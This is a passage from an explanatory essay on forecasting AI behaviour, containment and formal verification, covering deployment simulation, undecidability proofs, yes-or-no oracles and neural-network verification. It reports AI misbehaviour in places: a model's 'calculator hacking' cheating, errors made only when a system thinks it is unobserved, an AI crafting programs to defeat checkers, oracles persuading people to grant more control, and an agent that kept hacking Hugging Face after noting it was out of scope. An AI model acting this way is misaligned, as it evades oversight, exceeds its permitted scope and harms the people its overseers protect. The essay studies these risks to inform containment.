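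Researchers can also make tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The new model suspected a test about as rarely as models do in real use. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after its release, and later checked the forecasts.

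When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. The researchers badly underestimated a kind of cheating they call calculator hacking, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in the tools available to the model, and they may be able to reduce these differences.

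These predictions are among the most useful made about a commercial AI system's behaviour, because they gave rates in advance and the researchers scored them. They cover single replies in ordinary conversations, and provide much less information about an agent that works for a week or about situations that have not yet come up in conversations.

### Systematic and erratic errors

Two systems with the same failure rate can differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose two agents each answer the same 100 questions many times, and both are wrong 10% of the time. One always gets the same ten questions wrong, while the other has a 10% chance of getting each question wrong on every attempt.

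The first agent's errors are systematic. Once testers have found the ten questions, they know exactly when it will fail, but asking it again or taking a majority vote won't help. The second agent's errors are erratic, so nobody can predict which answers will be wrong. But its failure rate is easy to estimate, and a majority vote over three independent attempts cuts it from 10% to 2.8%.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of error language models make. They used a standard formula:

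error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If we score each answer as 0 or 1 and use squared error, it is 0% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

They ran Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models at least 30 times per question on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain some of this, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate. The pattern may still reflect the questions more than the models, since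 a long chain of reasoning can make more of the wrong answers look plausible.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The LessWrong user RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. In most of the experiments, larger models' errors were as erratic as those of smaller models, or less so. More importantly, error-incoherence measures what share of a model's error is random, not how large the error is. A model that almost never fails can have a very high error-incoherence if its few failures are random, and still be able to pursue a goal. A reply on behalf of the paper conceded that the word "coherence" had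 caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

RobertM is right that the results don't show what a superintelligence would do. They are more useful for predicting how current agents will fail on long tasks. If the errors are mostly erratic, a developer can estimate their rate from repeated trials and reduce it by combining attempts. In one of Hägele and colleagues' experiments, averaging the answers from E attempts divided the variance by E, as expected from theory. However, an agent that acts in the real world often gets only one attempt, so any averaging has to happen before it acts. For example, a company can ask its payments agent to check an invoice five times before paying it.

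Finding what triggers systematic errors requires tests under varied conditions. The measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI* can't detect a systematic error that a system makes only when it believes nobody is testing it, because the system wouldn't make that error during the tests.

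## Judging what unpredictability means for containment

Tests can make a dangerous failure unlikely, but they can rarely rule one out. Containment limits the damage if one happens. Only some kinds of containment work without a forecast of what the AI will do.

### Four kinds of containment

Isolation cuts a system off from the outside, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection, perhaps inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Engineers have to know every connection the computer has, but they don't have to know what the system will try to do. But Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation also gives up the benefits of having the system. Once people read its outputs, someone has to consider how the outputs will affect those people.

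Limits on permissions and resources restrict what a connected system can do. The company with the payments agent could give it access to only one bank account and hold no more than $20,000 in that account. If the bank refuses overdrafts and the agent can't reach any other money, the agent can't lose more than $20,000 before someone tops up the account. The company needs to forecast the agent's behaviour only to estimate how much of the $20,000 the agent is likely to lose. The company also has to consider permissions together, because an agent allowed to read customer records and email anyone can email those records to anyone.

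Limits on capability make the system unable to do something, such as design a virus. They require the most knowledge of the AI, because developers have to show that no input will bring out the ability. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish removing an ability from suppressing it. Training a model to refuse certain requests mostly suppresses the ability. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, but they have to find nearly all of it, and the model may use harmless text to work out what is missing. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that developers should combine these methods with limits on the surrounding system, since none is enough alone.

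Shutting down an agent can require a lot of prediction or almost none. A timer that stops the agent every evening works whatever the agent is doing. An emergency switch is useful only if people notice the emergency in time, so they have to know what to look for and how quickly harm could occur. If an agent can empty an account in ten minutes, a switch won't help staff who check on it once an hour.

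The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists similar measures as "capability control", along with incentives such as rewards that humans control. Incentives aren't containment in the sense used here, because they work only if people correctly predict how the AI will respond.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known argument that containment is impossible concerns a checker that examines programs and lets them run only if they are harmless. The argument relies on a 1930s result about whether programs stop.

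A program that calculates someone's tax should eventually stop and give an answer, to use an example from *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024). A faulty one might run forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly tells, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method:

1. Suppose a program H can always tell whether a given program stops on a given input.
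2. Then a programmer can write another program, D, which takes the code of any program X and uses H to find out whether X stops when its input is its own code.
3. If H's answer is that X stops, D runs forever. If H's answer is that X runs forever, D stops.
4. Now run D on its own code. If H's answer is that D stops, D runs forever. If H's answer is that D runs forever, D stops.
5. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

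In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result about properties of what programs compute, such as giving the answer 7 when the input is 1. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no single method can tell, for every program, whether it has the property. This matters for safety because safety depends on what a program does. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, some of which are easy to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

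### The proof about harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to harm. They imagine a perfect harm detector, Harm, which takes any program and its input and correctly tells whether running the program would harm humans. They also assume that there is a procedure called HarmHumans, which harms people and then finishes. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates, cut off from the outside world, so running it hurts nobody.
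3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans.
4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If T never stops, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful part.
5. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I, so anyone could use Harm on HaltHarm to find out whether T stops.
6. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, Harm cannot exist.

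Containment, as they define it, also requires letting harmless programs run, so a strategy that worked correctly for every program would need to compute Harm. They conclude that the containment problem has no computable solution.

The proof is correct, and even a short program can be very hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared in November 2026. The conjecture has no exceptions below 4 × 10^18, so the program will look harmless in any test anyone is likely to run.

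### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows only that no single method can be right about every program. *On Controllability of AI*, though pessimistic about containment, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, made the same objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

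Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, an example that has since become evidence for this objection. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of states can. To find the five-state busy beaver, mathematicians had to work out which five-state machines ever stop, and about 40 cases were still open. A group of volunteers settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although no single method can work out which machines stop for every number of states.

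A checker can also refuse any program it can't clear. The theorem rules out a checker that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run, but a checker that refuses everything will stop every harmful program. Some operating systems use a more useful version, called eBPF, which lets a small add-on program run in the system's core only if it can prove the program safe.

This kind of checker always rejects some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program, only slightly longer than the checker. The program runs the checker on its own code and opens the safe only if the checker approves it. A checker that never approves a harmful program can't approve this one, so the safe stays shut and the program is harmless.

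The number of safe programs a checker rejects depends on the checker and the programs. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs with up to four simple instructions. For 98.2% of them, methods that never gave a wrong verdict could determine whether the program was safe. A cruder rule, which accepts only machines with no forbidden action in their description, accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

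A time limit makes the question decidable. If a program may run for only an hour, a checker can run a copy in isolation for an hour and observe the result. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be much faster than this and always be right, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. In a simulation, eight checkers each judged a program written to defeat it, and only the checker that used the full time was right.

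Most programs aren't written to defeat a checker. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about ordinary software, but much less so about a very capable AI that might write programs specifically to get past the checker.

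Limits on memory are less helpful. A computer with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so the question is decidable, but nobody can answer it by checking them all. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about neural networks. A single run of an ordinary network always finishes because it takes a fixed number of calculations. Developers could in principle try every input, but there are far too many. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may never stop unless its developers limit the number of steps.

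Melo and colleagues think developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to prove things about a finished system. They also suggest a filter that substitutes a harmless output for any that breaks a stated rule. Someone has to write that rule, but the filter can work without anyone predicting what the network will produce.

Engineers can also block the harmful step without determining whether the program would ever reach it. Suppose HarmHumans works by opening a valve at a chemical plant. If the computer has no way to operate the valve, HaltHarm hurts nobody, whether or not T ever stops.

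### Systems as complex as the world

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Formal verification can handle restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think these won't be enough because people will want a superintelligence to work on problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. In their view, such a machine must be able to run any program, use the state of the world as input and take at least one harmful action.

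Under these assumptions, saying that engineers deal with particular programs is not a complete reply. A machine that can run any program is one particular program, and its input could instruct it to run any program T and then do something harmful. So no method can tell for every input whether the machine will do harm.

CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out the steps of any program, but this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. CSER adds that AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

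The assumption that a harmful action is available matters most for containment. If a machine's only harmful action is opening the valve, engineers can disconnect the valve. But a system that helps manage an epidemic might do harm through almost anything it recommends. Alfonseca and colleagues may well be right that such a system would be much less useful without this influence. However, that is a claim about what people will want from AI, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

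They also concede that approximate methods could make the error rate when judging harm arbitrarily small, though never zero. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about machines that learn. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reviews this and other results on the difficulty of verification, including for neural networks, and stresses that these are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

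### Jilk's argument about outcomes

Even a filter that works perfectly may not prevent harm, because a rule about a system's outputs is different from a rule about their consequences. Jilk (2016) argues this in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, using a simple model in which an agent alternately receives an input and produces an output. A rule divides the possible histories of inputs and outputs into good and bad.

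Jilk uses Rice's theorem to show that no automatic method can tell, for every agent, whether it will always follow a given rule. Developers may still be able to prove that a particular agent will, but they would need a new proof each time they changed the code, and the proof would have to cover everything the agent might learn. Jilk therefore considers a filter that checks each proposed output against the rule and blocks any that don't comply. Developers could prove once that the filter works, and wouldn't have to change it when the agent learned something new.

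But somebody still has to choose a rule that prevents bad outcomes. Jilk argues that choosing one for an agent that acts in the physical world would require a complete model of the world, to work out which outputs lead to which outcomes. Physics is incomplete, chaos limits prediction even where the laws are known, and models of human behaviour are much worse than models of physics. Microprocessor makers check their designs very carefully, but those checks could not ensure that people would use the chips only to build safe AI.

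The rule "never kill a human" is hard to make precise. A list of forbidden ways to kill people will always leave some out. A rule against causing a death needs no list, but someone has to define what counts as causing one. Jilk thinks proving that an agent has good intentions doesn't help much either, because the proof wouldn't cover how the agent carries them out or what happens next.

Jilk is right that nobody can guarantee good outcomes in general, but some outcomes follow much more directly from an agent's outputs than others. A limit on payments can come close to guaranteeing that no more than $20,000 leaves an account, because that depends on the bank's software and a few other things that people can check. But no filter can guarantee that the payments agent won't damage the company's reputation, which depends on how thousands of people react. Jilk's argument is about certainty and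 general AI, and he allows that similar methods may be useful for narrow systems or provide some confidence about general ones. He also warns that there is no clear line between restrictions that guarantee good outcomes and restrictions with gaps.

### Does unpredictability make containment more useful or less?

If people could predict exactly what an AI would do, they could avoid running it in situations where it would do harm. The less they can predict, the more they need barriers that work whatever it does. Leaving out a network cable is one such barrier, and it works equally well whether the system has good intentions, has bad ones or is badly confused.

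A recent incident also shows the risk of relying on an agent's own judgment about what it should do, rather than on a barrier outside the agent that doesn't depend on that judgment. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent, which noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but concluded that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

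The opposing argument is that an AI is useful only if its outputs reach people. *On Controllability of AI* cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote that a system that lets no information out "is impossible, or at least pointless". *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. Even a perfectly boxed oracle can affect the world through its answers, perhaps by persuading people to give it more control. Designers also can't foresee every way a system more capable than they are might do harm. Containment can hold a system whose behaviour its designers can't predict, but only if the system's capabilities don't exceed what the containment can withstand.

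Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different barriers. The limit on a bank balance holds whatever the agent is thinking, as long as the agent can't alter the bank's records. But when a chemist follows a recipe from an AI, the chemist's judgement is the only barrier, and it may fail if the recipe contains something the chemist doesn't understand. Unpredictability weakens containment most where a person or a filter has to decide whether the content of an output is safe. Haider argues that complete containment is impossible but still recommends imperfect containment with monitoring and human oversight.

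### The AI's own limited foresight

An AI also has trouble predicting the world, which makes some barriers more effective. Chaos tends to ruin long plans that can't be corrected along the way, so people can make a system safer by limiting how many times it can respond to events and how much it learns about the results. These limits don't help against a harmful answer that works immediately, such as dangerous instructions that someone follows the same day.

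Limited foresight also makes accidents more likely. As Jilk points out, an agent can't accurately predict the consequences of its actions any more than its developers can. Even an agent that wants exactly what its developers want may therefore do harm by mistake, so it still needs limits on what it can spend or change.

### A system that can only answer yes or no

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an oracle that can choose only from a short list of permitted answers, in the extreme case only yes or no. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) also lists yes-or-no answers as a way to limit what an oracle can do.

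Suppose a laboratory wants an AI system to identify the best antibiotic among 1,024 numbered compounds. The laboratory asks whether the best one is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. Ten yes-or-no answers narrow the list to one compound, because 2^10 = 1,024. For the same reason, the system can't send more than 1,024 different messages in ten answers, even if each question depends on the previous answers. An ordinary language model that writes 1,000 tokens could produce about 10^5,000 different messages.

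The scientists don't have to predict the answers, because they can prepare for all of them. If they would be willing to test any compound on the list, the worst the system can do is pick the worst one. If assessing each possible message takes an hour, one person could assess all 1,024 in about six months. With 20 answers, there would be over a million messages, which would take more than 500 years. The count also has to include everything the scientists can observe, so if the system may decline to answer, ten questions allow 3^10 = 59,049 messages.

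But the system can't suggest a compound that isn't on the list. To get a new 10,000-byte program from it, users would need 80,000 yes-or-no answers. The system would then have chosen every bit of the program, so running it would be just as risky as if the system had written it directly. The restriction makes the system safer only as long as it also keeps people from getting long, original answers.

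Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones, but warn that answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit answer. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, but this is safe only if they can check the first half before asking for the second. They should also reward each oracle only for its current answer, so that it has no incentive to plan across questions.

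Even a one-bit answer can do harm if people act on it. If a trusted system publicly answered yes when asked whether a bank would fail this week, customers might withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke studied this kind of effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. Publishing a prediction of 10.5 raises the profit to 10.5, so the prediction is correct. A system rewarded for accurate published predictions would therefore learn to make self-fulfilling ones.

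Their solution is to hide some answers from everyone and reward the system only for those. In the experiment, the error on hidden answers fell to zero. The published answers still had errors, because the system was predicting what would happen if nobody read them. It is therefore better to ask questions whose answers don't depend on who knows them, such as whether a compound kills a certain bacterium.

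The scientists must also decide whether to trust the system at all. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying this with chess players who receive advice from an AI that may be trying to make them lose. This risk is high enough that players would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it, so the advice is useful only if they can tell good from bad. The paper describes restricted oracles as only moderately promising and likely to work for a short time at best. The laboratory is in an easier position than the chess player because it can test the chosen compound in a dish before giving it to anyone. A bad answer may therefore waste only a few days' work.

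## Choosing a property and trying to prove it

A limit on an agent is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Testers can send the bank's software a million payments above $5,000 that lack a second approval and check whether it refuses them all. Formal verification can show that it would refuse every such payment, including kinds nobody thought to test.

### From a requirement to a checked proof

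Verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of the requirement. In this case, the specification might say that the software never releases a payment above $5,000 unless its records hold a second person's approval. Engineers then describe the software in a language with exact rules, which may be the programming language itself, and try to prove that the requirement follows from that description.

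Suppose only one instruction in the program releases money, and the program always checks the amount and the approvals just before it. For any payment, there are three cases:

- The amount is $5,000 or less, so the requirement doesn't apply.
- The amount is higher and there is a second approval, so the requirement is met.
- The amount is higher and there is no second approval, so the program refuses.

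These cases cover every payment anyone could request, so the proof is complete. Proofs about real software have many more cases, such as someone withdrawing an approval while a payment is going through.

People easily miss a case in a proof, so they use a program called a proof checker to check every step. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs a good task for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

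The checker might have a bug too. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that every verifier needs another verifier to check it, so people can never be completely certain. This is true, but the remaining doubt can be very small. A proof checker can be a short program that many experts have read, and a second team can write another checker and run the same proof through it.

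A mistake in the specification is usually a bigger worry. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) notes that nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and argues that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible, because developers use machine learning when they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, yet making the result safe would require that list. This argument may well rule out proving that a system is safe in every respect, but it doesn't rule out proving that the system meets one requirement people can state, such as the $5,000 limit.

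### Carrying bounds through a network

The same approach works for neural networks. Many of them use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two ReLU neurons, whose inputs a and b can be any numbers from 0 to 1:

p = max(0, a − b)

q = max(0, b)

output = p + q

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, p and q each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound holds for infinitely many inputs, but it is too loose to prove the requirement.

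The bound is loose because p can reach 1 only when b is 0, while q can reach 1 only when b is 1. A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the inputs into two groups. If b is at most 0.5, then p is at most 1 and q at most 0.5. If b is at least 0.5, then p is at most 0.5 and q at most 1. The output is at most 1.5 either way, which completes the proof.

If the arithmetic is exact, this method is sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is true, even when the bounds are loose. Loose bounds can, however, stop it from proving a true statement.

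A verifier can also split the problem into cases according to whether each neuron's total is positive. If a is greater than b, the output is a − b + b, which is a. Otherwise it is b. So the network returns the larger of its two inputs, and its output never exceeds 1. This method gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with each neuron, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2^300 cases.

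Another of Bollig's examples is a network with three neurons and untidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it too seems to return roughly the larger input. Going through the combinations shows that, for all inputs from 0 to 10, the output is at most 0.006 below the larger input and at most 0.853 above it. The largest error is at inputs 10 and 0, where the network returns 10.853. Testing only the first two pairs would have made the network look much more accurate than it is.

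### What people have proved about software

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs can access. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year, which is far too slow for most software.

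Language models could make this much cheaper. By late 2025, coding assistants could write proofs with guidance from human experts, and the same article expected full automation within years. Kleppmann argues that much cheaper verification would let people verify much more software.

Even then, each proof would cover only the property people chose. A proof of memory safety, for example, shows that a program never reads or writes memory outside the areas set aside for it, but the program can still calculate the wrong answer. Such a proof is valuable, particularly for software meant to contain an AI, because attackers often exploit memory errors to break into computers.

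### What people have proved about networks

Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest one, in which 13 tools attempted 3,618 tasks. For each task, a tool had a limited time to prove that a network met a requirement or to find an input that violated the requirement. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

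The winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool from several universities that combines bounds with splitting. Second place went to vibecheck, which a small team at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

| Networks | Weights | Typical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Sentences with the same meaning get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable advice to turn |
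| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slightly changing every pixel doesn't change the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing one or more pixels doesn't change the label |

A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times larger than VGG-16 and 13 million times larger than those transformers, which had only two or three layers. The requirements are also much simpler than anything people would want to prove about an agent, and most cover only small changes to particular inputs.

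A proof about the sentence classifiers can fall well short of what people want to know. One of these classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are treated as the coordinates of a point. The researchers reworded a sentence in many ways, found the smallest box containing the resulting points, and used the tools to try to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but the classifier may still mislabel a rewording whose point falls outside the box.

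The tools can also be wrong. One of the 13, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a requirement holds without having proved it, and its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. The competition therefore includes networks with hard-to-find planted violations, to catch tools that report a requirement holds when it doesn't.

### What the hardness results assume

Several theorems show that neural networks can be extremely difficult to verify. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a simple requirement is NP-complete. Such an input is easy to check once found, but every known method for finding one takes exponentially long on some networks.

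The result holds because a network can contain such a puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 1 for true or 0 for false. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one is true and 0 if none is. A network can combine thousands of such conditions and output 1 only if they all hold. Another part of the network can reject inputs between 0 and 1. A method that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach 1 would solve all these puzzles quickly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that the problem is still NP-complete when each layer has only four neurons, as long as there can be many layers.

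*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each position takes information from exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. A small transformer can count to 2^(2^N), where N grows with its size, so the shortest input it accepts may be far longer than any real model will ever read. If N is 10, 2^(2^N) has 309 digits.

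For some other kinds of transformer, the problem is undecidable. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can learn to do. Even checking whether a C-RASP program accepts any input at all is undecidable, because inputs can have any length and the program can count without limit. Yet their software needed at most 300 seconds to find and verify a program for each of their benchmarks. This shows that an undecidable problem can have many easy cases, but C-RASP programs describe simple patterns such as correctly nested brackets, so the result is still far from verifying a chatbot.

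Agarwal (2026), whose work Großmann summarises, applies similar reasoning to alignment. Deciding whether a system has a given alignment property for all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. The undecidability also follows from Rice's theorem.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* extends this to systems that rewrite themselves. It proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting certificates. However, the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular rewrite is safe. A system could be required to submit a proof with each rewrite, and a checker outside its control could reject any rewrite without a valid one. Such a system could keep changing, though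 it would have to forgo some improvements that are safe but can't be proved so.

### Yao's result about error rates

Yao shows that deciding whether a system is safe for every input is coNP-complete. CoNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems where a single counterexample, here an unsafe input, proves that the answer is no. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The system is safe for every input only if the formula is true for all values of its variables, and checking that can take exponentially long.

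Yao claims that the difficulty remains when people tolerate a few errors. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful AI, and says this is too strict to verify for any sufficiently complex system. But the proof only covers tolerances below 2^−m, where m is the number of true-or-false inputs. For a tolerance of one in a billion, m can be at most 29, which allows only about 540 million combinations of inputs, and a computer could try them all.

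For larger systems, the theorem doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion. If three billion randomly chosen inputs produced no failures, we could be 95% confident that the share of unsafe inputs was below that tolerance. So the more inputs a system has, the smaller the tolerances to which the theorem applies, which is the opposite of what Yao says.

A better argument for ignoring averages, from Yao, is that a very capable system may search for the rare inputs where its safeguards fail. Random testing gives little protection against that, so developers would need a proof that covers every input. How hard such a proof is to find depends on the system.

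### Worst cases and systems built for proof

A hardness theorem shows that some systems of a certain kind are very hard to verify, but not that most of them are, or that the one an engineer cares about is. The collision-avoidance networks each have 300 neurons, so there are up to 2^300 combinations to consider. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, each task took from seconds to days. Some runs never finished, but many did, because good bounds rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

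Developers can also make networks easier to verify. One method, certified training, rewards a network during training for having tight bounds. For six image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on the other 2,994, including 14% of the tasks for the hardest network.

This reduces accuracy. The best network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel's brightness correctly labelled only 58% of ordinary test images in a task with ten categories. For about 35% of the images, the tool could prove that the label was right and that no change within that limit would alter it. Ordinary image classifiers are far more accurate but come with no such proof.

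How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it calculates its outputs. A program called Relusplitter turns a network into one that gives the same outputs but is harder to verify. Designers can instead choose a structure that makes verification easier, such as that of lattice networks, which specialised methods can verify quickly.

Systems built for verification can therefore avoid the worst cases. If engineers reject any software that lacks a proof, an AI that deliberately makes its software hard to verify will only get it rejected. But nobody has built a leading language model this way, and small image classifiers built for verification lose accuracy, which suggests that it would be difficult.

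### Are safe systems infinitely rare?

Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero among all the policies (rules that turn inputs into actions) a ReLU network can have. A set with measure zero has no volume, like a line on a dartboard that a randomly thrown dart has no chance of hitting exactly.

The proof contains two contradictory claims. The first is that if a network's safety margin is strictly larger than required, an arbitrarily small change to its weights can push the margin below the requirement. The second is that the margin changes continuously with the weights. The second claim is correct, and it implies that any sufficiently small change leaves such a margin larger than required.

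The two-neuron network is a good counterexample. Its output must not exceed 1.5, and it never exceeds 1. The network has five weights, each equal to 1 or −1. Even if all five change by up to 10%, in any combination, the output never exceeds 1.43. The safe settings therefore include a five-dimensional box with sides of 0.2 and a small but nonzero volume of 0.00032.

Yao's own simulation also suggests that safe policies do not have measure zero. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing a hazard. This is a looser definition of safety, but if the policies that meet it had measure zero, the simulation should have found none.

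We could infer little about trained systems from even a correct proof that safe policies are extremely rare, because training doesn't choose policies at random. Only a tiny share of weight settings produce grammatical English, yet training routinely finds them. Yao replies that a training path is a one-dimensional curve, which will almost certainly miss a sufficiently thin set. But Yao assumes that the safe set is thin, and doesn't account for the fact that training moves the weights towards whatever it rewards. The hard part is rewarding the right thing, and the size of the safe set is little guide to how hard that is.

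How rare a property is among random policies also depends on the system around the network. Very few random policies would keep every payment below $5,000 on their own, but all of them would if the bank's software blocked payments of $5,000 or more.

### World model, specification and verifier

Some researchers want to prove much more than limits on software. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should build powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements they set, and that AI itself could find the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues developed a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

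- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI plans how to run a power grid. The world model might describe the power lines and give a range for future demand. The specification might be that the chance of overloading a line in the next hour is below one in a million. The AI submits a plan with a proof that it meets the specification. A program called a gatekeeper carries out the plan only if the proof is valid, so nobody has to predict which plan the AI will choose.

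Such a proof can cover an unlimited period. Suppose that each minute, a cooling system halves any deviation from the target temperature and disturbances add at most 1 degree. If the deviation is at most 2 degrees now, it will be at most 1 + 1 = 2 degrees in a minute, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. So it will never exceed 2 degrees, even though nobody can forecast the disturbances. The range from −2 to 2 degrees is a certificate, a mathematical object that is easy to check once found. For more complicated systems, an AI can search for the certificate.

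The proof applies to the real grid only if the world model is accurate enough, and nobody has a nearly accurate enough model for a system that deals with people. But a world model can allow for what we don't know by giving ranges instead of exact values, as the one for the cooling system does.

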